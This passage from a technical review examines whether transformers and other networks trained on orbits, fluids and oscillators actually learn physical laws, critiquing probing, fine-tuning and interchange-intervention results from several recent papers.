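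Over a short step, a quantity changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved. A network that predicts well must represent the distance moved, and the derivation assumes that a linear map can recover it. A fixed probe, however, has to use one average slope for every state. This works well when the slope barely changes, but for gravity, the slope of $1/r^2$ is $-2/r^3$, which is a thousand times steeper at one astronomical unit than at ten.

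This bound supports less than Internò and colleagues claim. Their claim that the probe fails if the network predicts badly doesn't follow from an upper bound, because the actual error may be far below it. The bound also applies to the change in a quantity, while PhyIP predicts the quantity itself. And it assumes a network that adds a displacement to the current state, whereas the transformer of Vafa and colleagues predicts one of 7,000 bins.

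A deeper problem is that the derivation does not use a force law, so it applies to any network of the right form that predicts accurately, including one that fits ellipses. Where the bound is tight enough to guarantee a good probe, accurate prediction implies decodability, so decodability is not evidence that the network has learned anything more.

### Internal energy in simulated fluids

Internò and colleagues first applied PhyIP to three simulations from *The Well* (2024), a collection of physics simulations for machine learning. The simulations cover a turbulent layer of cooling gas, the outer part of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. The researchers trained four kinds of network to predict the next state of the gas, then probed the networks for the gas's total internal (thermal) energy. The probe applied the same linear map at every point of the grid and added up the results.

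The table gives the average percentage error in the energy on out-of-distribution simulations, with the formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's output. $P$ is pressure, $\rho$ is density and $v_r$ is the gas's velocity away from the star's center.

| Simulation | Network's own prediction error | Raw inputs | PhyIP | Full fine-tuning | Formula for energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent layer | 0.20 | 58.5% | 36.9% | 41.2% | $1.48P$ |
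| Red supergiant | 0.02 | 88.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% | $1.45P+0.42\rho v_r^2$ |
| Supernova | 0.30–0.40 | 142.1% | 140.4% | 18.3% | $0.35-0.06/(P+0.2)$ |

(The first two rows use the best of the four networks. The range in the last row covers all four.)

The supernova result is the best evidence against using fine-tuning to measure what a network has learned. All four networks predicted the explosion badly, and PhyIP found almost no trace of the energy in their activations. After full fine-tuning, the correlation between predicted and true energy was 0.71, but the network had learned about energy from the fine-tuning labels. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since the 18.3% error has a margin of plus or minus 18.5 points. Even so, a good score after fine-tuning says little about what a network had already learned unless an untrained network, fine-tuned in the same way, does worse. Vafa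 and colleagues made this comparison for Othello and the five-position line.

Internò and colleagues say that in the supernova test they took the energy from a table for nuclear matter, but *The Well* describes the gas in this simulation as an ideal gas. They also say they tested 27 environments with different gas densities and metallicities, but the dataset's page, *supernova explosion 64*, lists only one starting temperature, one density and one metallicity. It is unclear what the 27 environments were.

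The successful cases are less impressive than they look. In an ideal gas of single atoms, the internal energy per unit volume is exactly $1.5P$, where $P$ is the pressure, and the turbulent-layer network receives pressure as an input. The formula $1.48P$ therefore shows that the network kept the pressure in readable form, but not that it discovered a law.

The raw-input baseline should have been nearly perfect, because a linear map with a weight of 1.5 on pressure and zero on everything else gives the current energy exactly, and the energy changes little in one time step. Its reported error of 58.5% suggests that it was badly fitted. Internò and colleagues gave every grid point its own weights in the baseline, over 65,000 at the resolution they state, and list only nine simulations for fitting probes. PhyIP used the same few weights at every grid point. Its advantage over the baseline may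 therefore come from this difference in design and not from anything the network computed.

The second term in the supergiant formula resembles kinetic energy. Internò and colleagues accept it as a valid correction because its units match. But internal energy doesn't include the energy of the gas's overall motion, so the term is more likely an error in the probe's output.

The supergiant results also contradict the claim that accurate prediction makes physical quantities linearly decodable. Two of the networks had prediction errors of 0.05 and 0.04, compared with 0.09 for a U-Net, a standard design. But PhyIP's errors were 95.1% and 92.5% on those two networks and only 25.6% on the U-Net.

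### Forces on planets

For the orbits, Internò and colleagues used a transformer of the same size as Vafa and colleagues' and tried to obtain the force vector from it in six ways. They report these results on 50 out-of-distribution test sets:

| Method | Average error | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|
| PhyIP | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Linear probe on raw inputs | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 12.1% | 0.96 |
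| Probe with a hidden layer | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The paper's main evidence is the contrast between 0.91 and 0.05. By PhyIP's measure, the frozen network contained a good deal of information about force, while the fully fine-tuned network's force predictions were almost unrelated to the true forces.

Internò and colleagues also fitted probes at each block of the transformer. In the early blocks, the probe with a hidden layer did better than the linear one. The linear probe improved with depth and did best at the tenth block, where it performed about as well as the other probe. The network had evidently done some nonlinear computation that made force easier to read with a linear probe. They chose this block by its score on the same 50 test sets, which probably inflates PhyIP's score a little. They didn't report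 results for an untrained transformer or for random labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from training.

In our solar system, PhyIP's correlation was above 0.85 for most planets but only about 0.4 for Venus. For Uranus it was about 0.8 despite an average error of about 70%, which is possible because correlation ignores errors in overall scale. The fine-tuned network did far worse, with correlations near zero for the inner planets and about $-0.9$ for Jupiter.

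### What fine-tuning changed

To explain the collapse, Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The weights changed by less than 2% in the first five blocks and by about 10% in parts of the later blocks. They also measured CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two networks arrange the same inputs in the same pattern. It stayed near 1 in the early blocks and fell below 0.2 in the later ones.

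They then took the 20% of units in each block whose weights had changed most and found the unit that correlated best with each physical quantity. The best correlation fell by about 0.15 for the planet's speed and its distance from the sun, but didn't change for mass. They conclude that fine-tuning erased the quantities that change and kept the constant ones.

A fall of 0.15 is too small to call the information "erased." The measure is calculated for one unit at a time, whereas a linear probe combines all 768 activations, so the information could have moved to other units or spread across several. Fitting a new linear probe for speed and distance to the fine-tuned network would test this directly. The result for mass is also hard to interpret, because the paper reports only the change. If "mass" means the planet's mass, the paths contain almost no information about it, so there would have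 been little to lose.

The comparison between PhyIP and full fine-tuning is also uneven because the two methods were fitted to different data. Internò and colleagues list 10,000 trajectories for fitting the probe, but their fine-tuning data, copied from the solar-system test, cover only one star mass. In the original test, the fine-tuned network had to fill in forces on the same eight orbits that supplied its labels. Internò and colleagues also tested it on other systems, where any model trained on one star mass might do badly. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, they would have to fine-tune the network on the probe's 10,000 trajectories.

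Large training steps may have made the damage worse. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, and Internò and colleagues list a rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues tried rates up to 0.0005 and chose 0.0002 for their force arrows. Their original training used 0.0006. Larger steps generally disturb a trained network more, so the drift that Internò and colleagues measured may exceed the drift in the original experiment.

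Last-layer fine-tuning gives another reason for doubt. In its usual form, it freezes the rest of the network and so can't corrupt what the earlier layers represent, yet its correlation was only 0.65. Some of the gap to PhyIP must then come from the choice of layer, the labels or the training procedure.

### Whether narrow data explain the original failure

Internò and colleagues attribute the collapse to narrow fine-tuning data. Every star in their copy of the dataset has a mass of exactly 1, and most of the forces are close to 1 in size. A network can fit such data without tracking how force depends on the star's mass, and can fit most of it without tracking how force depends on distance.

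This account of the solar-system test is plausible because all eight planets orbit the same sun and the rescaled forces on most of them stay close to 1. If it is correct, the inaccurate force arrows are weak evidence of what the network represented before fine-tuning.

It doesn't explain the larger test on 10,000 simulated systems, where the star masses ranged from 0.5 to 5 and Vafa and colleagues didn't rescale the forces.

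Internò and colleagues mix up the two tests when they discuss formulas. The formula they print for the fine-tuned network, with its nested sines, is the first of the five that Vafa and colleagues obtained from the larger test, with the same constants, so a narrow range of star masses can't have produced it. They also argue that the fine-tuned network couldn't express the inverse-square law because it had lost the distance $r$, but $r$ appears twice in that formula.

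Fine-tuning on the 10,000 systems may have damaged the network in some other way. For example, a few very large forces dominated the error that this fine-tuning minimized. Internò and colleagues didn't measure the drift in that experiment, so their explanation is untested where the original evidence is strongest.

### How much of Newton's law the probe found

An average error of 24.5% is large for a claim to have recovered a law. Under an inverse-square law, misjudging the planet's distance by roughly a tenth would produce an error of about that size. The oracle in the original study was accurate enough for symbolic regression to return Newton's formula.

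The formulas from PhyIP's output are much further from Newton's. Internò and colleagues print three for the size of the force:

| Formula | Behavior |
|---|---|
| $\dfrac{1}{1/r+1.16}$ | Rises with distance |
| $\sin(\sin(\sin(0.07r)+0.48))$ | Rises until $r$ is about 22, then falls |
| $\dfrac{0.1}{r^2}+\sin(\dots)$ | Depends on the contents of the sine |

Between distances 1 and 10, the first formula rises from 0.46 to 0.79, while Newton's force falls to a hundredth of its initial value. The third formula is the basis for the claim that the probe recovered the inverse-square law. Its first term has the right form, but Internò and colleagues shorten the second to "sin(...)", so a reader can't tell how much of the prediction comes from each term. If $r$ is in astronomical units, the first term is below 0.01 at distances beyond about 3.2, and more than 90% of the training planets have orbits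 larger than that. A sine can be as large as 1, so the sum could behave quite unlike gravity for most planets.

None of the three formulas contains the product of the two masses. The planet's mass can't be determined from its path, so it couldn't have appeared in the formulas unless the researchers supplied it some other way. For the same reason, no probe could predict the actual forces to within 24.5% from the paths alone if the planets' masses varied as widely as in the original data. Either the masses varied much less in the tests, or Internò and colleagues rescaled the forces to remove the planet's mass. In both cases, the probe's score doesn't show whether the network had learned how force depends on that mass.

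Some correlation is also to be expected simply because force depends on position. Suppose the targets are arrows of length 1 that point toward the sun, as they would be for circular orbits after rescaling. The arrow at position $\mathbf{r}$ is $-\mathbf{r}/|\mathbf{r}|$. A linear probe that knows only the position can output $-\mathbf{r}$ times a constant, which always has the right direction and gets only the length wrong. If the distances are spread evenly between 0.3 and 42 astronomical units, as in the training data, the correlation between this output and the true arrows is

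$$\frac{\text{average of } r}{\sqrt{\text{average of } r^2}} \approx \frac{21.2}{24.3}\approx 0.87$$

Elongated orbits would lower this figure, but it comes from a probe with no information about how gravity weakens with distance. The reported raw-input baseline is only 0.45, perhaps because the targets were different or because this baseline was badly fitted too.

Position is easier to read in some parts of the original network than in others. Liu and colleagues found only a rough linear map of space in the input vectors that represent coordinate bins, and neighboring positions weren't reliably close in it. This is compatible with PhyIP, which worked best nine blocks later, since the network may build a better map as it processes the sequence.

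### Several decodable laws at once

Vafa and colleagues avoided probes because a probe can't show which of several decodable states a network uses. This objection would hold even if the score were much better, and it also applies to force laws. For example, a network could have many units that each respond to planets in a particular band of distances. A weighted sum of these units can approximate $1/r^2$ if the units for nearby planets get large weights and the rest get small ones. With other weights, the same units can approximate $1/r^3$, or the pull of a spring, which grows with distance. Probes could therefore be trained to decode all three laws, though the network's predictions might not use any of them.

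Internò and colleagues could test for this by fitting PhyIP to false force laws. If force under a $1/r^3$ law were as easy to decode as gravity, the 0.91 would be evidence of little more than a good representation of distance. A more serious alternative than an arbitrary false law is that the network predicts orbits from Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues compared probes for forces with probes for the parameters of the ellipse in transformers they trained themselves.

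One network can also perform worse than another even when physical quantities can be read from its activations at least as accurately. *LeWorldModel* (2026) compares networks that learn from images to predict the effects of actions. In a simple environment with two rooms, its network matched or beat another, called PLDM, on every probe of the agent's position, but did worse at planning a route.

The PhyIP results make it hard to conclude from the inaccurate force vectors that the frozen network contained no information about force. But they don't show that the network uses Newton's law to predict orbits. To find out what it relies on, a researcher has to alter a physical quantity encoded in its activations and check whether the predicted orbit changes as the law requires.

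## Whether a network uses the quantities it represents

A network causally uses a quantity it represents if changing that quantity inside the network changes the output in the way its role implies. For example, Beckmann and colleagues could change the taxi network's next turn by editing the intersection it encoded as its position.

Recent experiments on physical systems have mostly looked at energy instead of force. Energy is attractive because it is an invariant, a quantity that stays constant while the system moves. As a frictionless pendulum swings, its angle and velocity change, but its energy doesn't.

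### The interchange test

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested for causal use by giving a network the energy of one state while it processed another. The test has five steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for energy to the activations of one layer. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ in the space of activations.
2. Pick a target state $s$ and a donor state $s'$ at random, and record the activations $\mathbf{h}(s)$ and $\mathbf{h}(s')$.
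3. Replace the target's component along $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ with the donor's, and leave the rest alone.
4. Let the network finish its calculation from the altered activations, and record the change $\Delta g$ in one number $g$ taken from its output.
5. Repeat this for many pairs, and correlate $\Delta g$ with the difference in energy between donor and target.

The third step is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}(s) + \hat{\mathbf{u}}\,\big(\hat{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\mathbf{h}(s') - \hat{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\mathbf{h}(s)\big)$$

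For example, suppose a layer has two activations, the energy direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the target's activations are $(1, 2)$. The target's component along the direction is $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$. If the donor's component is $3.2$, the difference is $1$, so the researcher adds the direction once and gets $(1.6, 2.8)$.

Liao and Cao call the correlation in the last step $\tau$. A value near 1 means the output follows the donor's energy, and a value near 0 means it doesn't. As controls, they repeat the test with a random direction and with a probe fitted to shuffled energies, both of which should give a $\tau$ of about 0.

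### Energy in pendulums, orbits and fluids

The main example is a small network that receives a pendulum's angle and velocity and predicts both at the next time step. A probe read the pendulum's energy from the network's activations with an $R^2$ of 1.00, but $\tau$ was $-0.01$. Liao and Cao then trained a new readout on the same frozen activations to output the largest angle the pendulum reaches, which depends only on its energy. With this readout, $\tau$ was $+0.97$.

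They report the same pattern in other systems:

| System | Quantity | Probe $R^2$ | $\tau$, next state | $\tau$, output trained on the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Central force | angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Wave | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Kepler orbit | energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
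| Kepler orbit | angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.04 | +0.35 |
| Poseidon-B (fluids) | kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

Poseidon-B, which another group had trained to predict fluid flows and similar systems, has 158 million weights. The other networks have fewer than 100,000 each. Unlike the orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues, the Kepler network receives the planet's velocity as well as its position.

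Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses an invariant. They report that the difference between the two $\tau$ scores predicted how well twelve small networks performed on out-of-distribution data.

Under a proposed algebraic rule, overwriting an invariant should change the next-state output if the invariant is roughly a weighted sum of the output's coordinates. The total momentum of two equal masses is an example, because it is proportional to the sum of their velocities. Overwriting should have no effect if the invariant is a nonlinear function of the coordinates, as energy is.

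Results from Poseidon-B give the rule some support. In a layer near the output, overwriting the total flow in one direction, which is a sum of velocities, gave a $\tau$ of $+0.36$, while overwriting kinetic energy gave $-0.04$. In the network's narrow middle layer, both gave $+0.06$, which Liao and Cao attribute to the many nonlinear steps between that layer and the output.

### Problems with both scores

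The high scores are nearly guaranteed because the new readout learned to output energy, or something that depends only on energy, from the frozen activations. Changing the energy represented in those activations should therefore change the readout's output. This confirms that the activations contain energy in usable form, which the probe had already shown. But the readout was not part of the original network, so the result doesn't show whether that network uses energy.

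The same problem affects the main evidence for the algebraic rule. Liao and Cao raised the score for momentum from negative to $+0.60$ by replacing the next-state output with $\text{asinh}(P)$, a function that always increases with the momentum $P$. This changed what the output was trained to predict as well as its algebra, though they describe it as a change in algebra alone.

Another reason the near-zero scores are weak evidence is that $g$ in the next-state test is a single coordinate of the predicted state, such as a pendulum's velocity, which is positive in one direction and negative in the other. If an experimenter replaced all of the target's activations with the donor's, the network would predict the donor's next state, including its energy. But if a high-energy donor is as likely to be swinging left as right, the change in predicted velocity would not correlate with the change in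 energy, and $\tau$ would be about 0 even after a complete swap. Comparing the predicted state's energy with the donor's would avoid this problem.

This may also explain the algebraic rule, since a sum of velocities correlates with each velocity. The rule would then describe the choice of $g$, not what the network does.

Overwriting one direction can also miss other copies of the same information. Liao and Cao trained pendulum networks of different widths to output energy. From 16 to 64 units, the probe's $R^2$ stayed at 0.98 but $\tau$ fell from $+0.70$ to $+0.19$, although both networks had to use energy to do their task. Liao and Cao therefore treat their positive scores as lower bounds, and by the same reasoning the near-zero scores are lower bounds too. They also overwrote up to 16 directions at once in the pendulum network and found no more effect than with random directions, but this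 check is uninformative if $g$ can't register the effect. In Poseidon-B, which has a U-Net design, side connections normally carry information around the middle layer, so an edit there would leave that information unchanged.

Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile:

- A correlation can't go below $-1$, but the paper reports $-1.02$ for momentum in a system of two masses on a spring, and $-0.69$ for the same case elsewhere.
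- The more conservative version of the test gives the pendulum's energy readout $+0.173$, not $+0.97$.
- The wave network trained on next states had an energy $R^2$ of only 0.13. The 0.99 in the table comes from a different network, trained on energy.
- The central-force and Kepler systems obey the same inverse-square law, but the scores for angular momentum are $+1.00$ and $+0.35$. The paper calls the Kepler system chaotic, though a planet and its star follow regular ellipses.

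Liao and Cao edited the layer where the probe worked best, but that may not be the layer where edits affect the output most. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that in a video-generating network with 30 blocks, probes for physical plausibility worked best at intermediate depth, while adding noise to the early blocks changed the output most. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that other video networks spread motion variables over many dimensions, which would also make single-direction edits less effective.

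### A test that can detect use

An arithmetic experiment gives much stronger evidence that a network can represent a quantity without using it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. With $D$ for the digit's position, counted from 0 at the right, the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

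where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod" means taking the remainder. For $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, the division gives 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder after dividing by 16 is 15. The networks were right 99.83% of the time on new combinations of number and base.

The formula suggests that the network calculates $N/B^D$ on the way to the answer. A probe predicted this quantity with an $R^2$ of 0.96 from the activations at the token for $D$, compared with 0.50 from the raw inputs. Darade and Thorat then replaced the information that the answer's tokens received from the $D$ token with information from another problem. The answer never changed when the two problems differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, but when they differed only in $D$, the network gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time.

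The answer's tokens were therefore getting $D$ from this token, not $N/B^D$, although a probe could read both there. The swap did change the answer for $D$, so an insensitive test can't explain the null results for $N$ and $B$. Those null results apply only to this one route through the network, but a wider search also found that information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly traveled separately until it reached the answer's tokens.

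### Why next-step prediction doesn't need energy

Liao and Cao are probably right about next-step prediction from the full state, even though their test is weak. Take a pendulum in units where its mass, its length and the strength of gravity are all 1. With angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, its acceleration is $-\sin\theta$ and its energy is $\frac{1}{2}\omega^2-\cos\theta$. If $\theta = 1$ and $\omega = 0.5$, a simple predictor with a time step of 0.02 calculates

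$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 1 + 0.02\times0.5 = 1.01 \qquad \omega_{\text{new}} = 0.5 - 0.02\times\sin(1) \approx 0.4832$$

The energy was $-0.4153$ before the step and is $-0.4151$ after it. It barely changed, although the calculation didn't use it.

In general, angle and velocity determine the next state, and energy is a function of the two, so it adds no information. Two of Liao and Cao's smaller results support this better than their main test does. The wave network trained on next states gave a low $R^2$ of 0.13. A pendulum network that had to pass everything through two units kept the state, but a linear probe could no longer recover the energy ($R^2$ of about 0.003). As with force laws, a probe can compute energy from the many units of a wider layer even if the network doesn't need it.

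Energy becomes useful when part of the state is missing. Someone who knows a pendulum's energy and angle can calculate its speed, though not its direction. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) studied a similar case in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B the past positions of three masses joined by springs, but not their velocities, and had it predict the third mass's motion. They estimated each activation's influence on the predicted digits from the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the activation would change the output. Activations that correlated more strongly with energy tended to have more influence when forecasts succeeded, but there was almost no such relationship when forecasts failed.

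This hints at causal use, but Song and colleagues didn't overwrite anything because they saw no clear way to build a direction that would move the model along a continuous physical quantity. Nearly all the failures were also of one kind, in which the model predicted an almost constant position.

### The method behind an oscillator's next step

Quantities that are necessary for next-step prediction make better targets. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers on the motion of a mass on a spring. The spring's stiffness and the time step $\Delta t$ varied between sequences, and the network received only positions $x$ and velocities $v$, so it had to infer from earlier observations how the system changes in one step.

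Without friction, the equation of motion is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{bmatrix}x\\v\end{bmatrix} = A\begin{bmatrix}x\\v\end{bmatrix}, \qquad A=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\-\omega_0^2&0\end{bmatrix}$$

where $\omega_0$ sets how fast the mass oscillates. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three methods the network might use, each with its own intermediate quantity:

- A linear multistep method combines several past states and their rates of change, and needs $A\Delta t$.
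- A Taylor expansion adds up correction terms for the current state, and needs powers of $A\Delta t$.
- The matrix exponential method multiplies the current state by a single matrix, $e^{A\Delta t}$, and is exact for any time step.

For this system, the matrix is

$$e^{A\Delta t} = \begin{bmatrix}\cos\omega_0\Delta t & \frac{1}{\omega_0}\sin\omega_0\Delta t\\ -\omega_0\sin\omega_0\Delta t & \cos\omega_0\Delta t\end{bmatrix}$$

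Suppose $\omega_0=1$ and the mass is at rest at $x=1$. A quarter of a cycle later, it is at $x=0$ with velocity $-1$. The matrix gives these values exactly, while a third-order Taylor expansion gives $x=-0.23$ and $v=-0.92$. The training data included time steps of up to a full cycle, so the approximate methods would often have been badly wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues judged whether a network uses a method by four criteria. First, a probe should be able to read a quantity that the method computes as an intermediate step. Second, networks that represent this quantity better should predict better. Third, the quantity should explain most of the variation in some layer's activations, which they measured with a reverse probe that calculates the activations from the quantity. Fourth, changing the quantity inside the network should change the predictions accordingly. They tested this by replacing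 a layer's activations with those the reverse probe calculated from the quantity alone.

| Result without friction | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probe $R^2$ | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between probe quality and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Highest share of activation variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks better than guessing after replacement | 44% | 44% | 72% |

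In a further test, they calculated the replacement activations for a different time step and checked whether the network predicted as if the data had that step. The matrix exponential again worked best. They also showed that activations built only from $e^{A\Delta t}$ would give the other two methods probe scores close to the observed ones, so those scores may be by-products of the network representing the matrix exponential.

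This is good evidence that many of these networks use the information in $e^{A\Delta t}$. Beating a guess is a low bar, however, and seven of the 25 networks didn't meet it. The evidence also can't identify the method uniquely. For example, the positions of a frictionless oscillator satisfy

$$x_{n+1} = 2\cos(\omega_0\Delta t)\,x_n - x_{n-1}$$

A network could use this rule, which wasn't among the candidates and requires only $\cos(\omega_0\Delta t)$. That number is an entry of the matrix, so replacing the matrix would change this network's predictions too.

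Whether a network can use such a rule depends partly on its design. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, studied one attention layer with everything else removed. An attention head combines earlier tokens using only positive weights, so one head can't add one past position and subtract another, which the rule requires when time steps are short. A single head failed on an oscillator that needed opposite signs, but two heads together succeeded.

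The results for an oscillator with friction were much weaker. The matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variance in a layer's activations, and all three methods together explained less than a quarter. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the network may use a method they hadn't considered, or that it needs less precision because the motion dies away. A list of candidate methods is useful only if it includes the one the network uses, and nobody could be sure of that for a system with an unknown law.

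### Correcting energy in long predictions

A one-step interchange test can't detect errors that build up over many steps. Bao studied these errors in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026), using DreamerV3, a network that compresses video frames into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. He trained three copies on video of a frictionless pendulum, with no physical labels.

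Bao then searched each network's internal state for an invariant. The candidates were polynomials in 12 coordinates of the state, and he scored each by

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average variance within a trajectory}}{\text{total variance}}$$

A good invariant has a ratio near 0, because it stays constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. The search used a second criterion, from mechanics, to choose among the best candidates. It never used the pendulum's angle, velocity or energy, but the quantities it found had correlations of 0.967 to 0.975 with the energy.

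That correlation alone means little, since the correlations in six untrained networks ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. A better control was a pendulum with friction, which has no such invariant. In three networks trained on it, the search found nothing that stayed nearly constant, and the correlations with energy were below 0.1.

When the frictionless networks predicted 50 steps without seeing new frames, the invariant $C$ drifted away from its starting value $C_0$. Bao corrected the internal state $\mathbf{z}$ after each step:

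$$\mathbf{z} \leftarrow \mathbf{z} - \alpha\,\big(C(\mathbf{z})-C_0\big)\frac{\nabla C(\mathbf{z})}{\|\nabla C(\mathbf{z})\|^2}$$

The gradient $\nabla C$ points in the direction that increases $C$ fastest, and $\alpha$ is roughly the share of the drift that each correction removes. At the highest $\alpha$, 0.4, the correction reduced the error in the predicted frames by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. Holding random polynomials constant instead raised the error by a median of 53.9%.

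The improvement is small, and Bao fitted and tested the invariant on the same 52 trajectories. In one network, 7 of the 20 random polynomials also reduced the error, one of them by 21.9%. The random polynomials are a weak baseline. Most of them should change as the pendulum swings, so holding them constant pushes the internal state away from its proper path.

A network that never uses energy could also produce Bao's result. The simple pendulum predictor above also wrongly adds a little energy at each step. Correcting the total energy would improve its long forecasts even though the predictor doesn't rely on energy, because errors in angle and velocity usually change the energy.

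### Conserved quantities and the two orbit predictors

For orbits, looking for conserved quantities could even favor the wrong answer. The energy of a light planet, per unit of its mass, is

$$E = -\frac{GM}{2L}$$

where $L$ is half the longest diameter of its ellipse. Its angular momentum per unit of mass is twice the area that the line from the sun sweeps in a unit of time. A Keplerian predictor fits the ellipse and keeps the sweeping rate constant, so it relies on angular momentum and, for a given sun, on the equivalent of energy. The Newtonian predictor steps forward from two positions and $GM$ and needs neither. Causal use of these invariants in an orbit network would therefore be better evidence for Kepler's method than for Newton's.

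Changing the encoded value of $GM$ would test more directly whether the network uses Newton's method. Doubling it should move the next predicted position another $GM\,d^2/r^2$ toward the sun, which is 0.04 in the earlier example of a circular orbit of radius 1 with a time step of 0.2. A Keplerian network might also respond, because $GM$ can be calculated from the ellipse and the sweeping rate, but there is no reason for its prediction to move by this amount at every distance from the sun.

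## Training choices that produce Keplerian or Newtonian transformers

Liu and colleagues changed how a transformer is trained to find out why the orbit transformer hadn't learned Newton's mechanics and what would make a similar network learn it. They changed the form in which the network receives positions, added noise to its training data, and limited how many past positions it could use. They conclude that a transformer that can use many past positions fits ellipses, while one that can use only the last two computes forces.

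### Neighboring positions as unrelated tokens

The orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues receives each coordinate as the label of one of 7,000 bins, rather than as a number. For each label, it looks up an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. These vectors are random when training starts, so those for 10.00 and 10.02 astronomical units are no more alike than those for 10 and −40. The transformer must therefore learn which labels are neighbors before it can work out distances, which a network given numbers could get by subtraction.

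Liu and colleagues measured how well the released orbit transformer had learned this. For each coordinate, they looked for a direction $\mathbf{t}$ along which the embeddings line up in the right order and with the right spacing:

$$\mathbf{t} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{t}}\ \sum_{k}\big(\mathbf{E}_k\cdot\mathbf{t}-x_k\big)^2$$

where $\mathbf{E}_k$ is the embedding of bin $k$ and $x_k$ is the bin's true position. The fit had an $R^2$ of about 0.86 for both coordinates. That sounds good, but for bins spread evenly from −50 to 50 it means a typical error of about 11 astronomical units, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit with positions read off in this way, the circle broke up into four clouds of points, one for each quadrant.

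To find out what controls the quality of this map, they trained small transformers on sine waves, with the height of the wave sorted into bins. They varied the number of bins $V$ from 64 to 1,024 and the number of training tokens $D$ from 6,400 to 102,400. The results closely fit the formula

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

For example, with 10,000 tokens and 128 bins, the formula gives $1-R^2\approx0.008$, a nearly perfect map. With 1,024 bins it gives 0.13, about as bad as in the orbit transformer. Reaching 0.008 with 1,024 bins would take about 11 times as much data, probably because each bin has to appear often enough for the network to learn where it belongs. Longer embeddings helped only up to about eight numbers per bin.

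Some of the advantage of fewer bins may come from the probe. The formula for $\mathbf{t}$ fits all the bins at once, with 32 adjustable weights because each embedding in these experiments had 32 numbers. Even random embeddings would give an $R^2$ of about 0.5 with 64 bins, compared with 0.03 with 1,024 bins. A rough correction for this lowers the exponent on $V$ from 1.33 to about 1.1, which is still a large effect.

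The formula doesn't explain the poor map in the original network. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts a $1-R^2$ of about one ten-millionth, but the measured value is 0.14. Liu and colleagues found that with 7,000 bins, the map improved much more slowly as they raised the data toward 100 million tokens, so the formula breaks down at far less data than the original experiment used. Once a network's later layers have learned to compensate for a bad map, improving the map may help little, but nobody has tested this.

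### A poor map at the input and a force signal in deeper layers

Liu and colleagues go too far in treating the poor map as enough to explain the missing force law. They call it a "deal breaker" because calculating a gravitational force requires a distance, which in turn requires accurate positions. But the orbit transformer predicts positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, which would be impossible if it could locate the planet only to within 11 astronomical units.

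Each bin still has its own embedding, so the input loses only detail finer than the width of a bin. However, the information doesn't lie along a straight line. Similarly, the tip of an hour hand identifies the hour, but no straight line across the clock face puts all twelve hours in order. A later layer can convert such a code into an ordinary scale with a nonlinear calculation.

Liu and colleagues found the poor map in the embeddings, while Internò and colleagues read the force signal from a much deeper layer. The two results are compatible because the blocks in between could compute the planet's approximate position.

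In the ICML version of their paper, Liu and colleagues write that without the right inductive biases "it is impossible to learn" the underlying law. Their embedding analysis supports only a weaker claim, that bins give the network more to learn and that the first layer of the trained network had only partly learned it.

### Continuous coordinates and noisy contexts

The simplest way to avoid unrelated tokens is to have the network take in and output coordinates as numbers. This makes the task regression instead of classification among bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried both and found that bins worked better.

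Liu and colleagues traced the weakness of regression to errors that build up. They simulated single planets with $GM=1$, eccentricities from 0 to 0.8, and orbits whose longest diameter was between 1 and 4. Each sequence had 100 positions, 0.2 time units apart. The network received the first 50 and predicted the rest one at a time, adding each prediction to its input. Its errors started small but grew, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this problem because every output is one of a fixed set of positions. Rounding can therefore remove a small error, and the planet can't leave the grid.

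Their remedy was to add random noise to the input positions during training but keep the correct answer free of noise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \big\|\mathbf{r}_{i+1} - f(\mathbf{r}_i+\sigma\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i,\ \dots,\ \mathbf{r}_0+\sigma\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_0)\big\|^2$$

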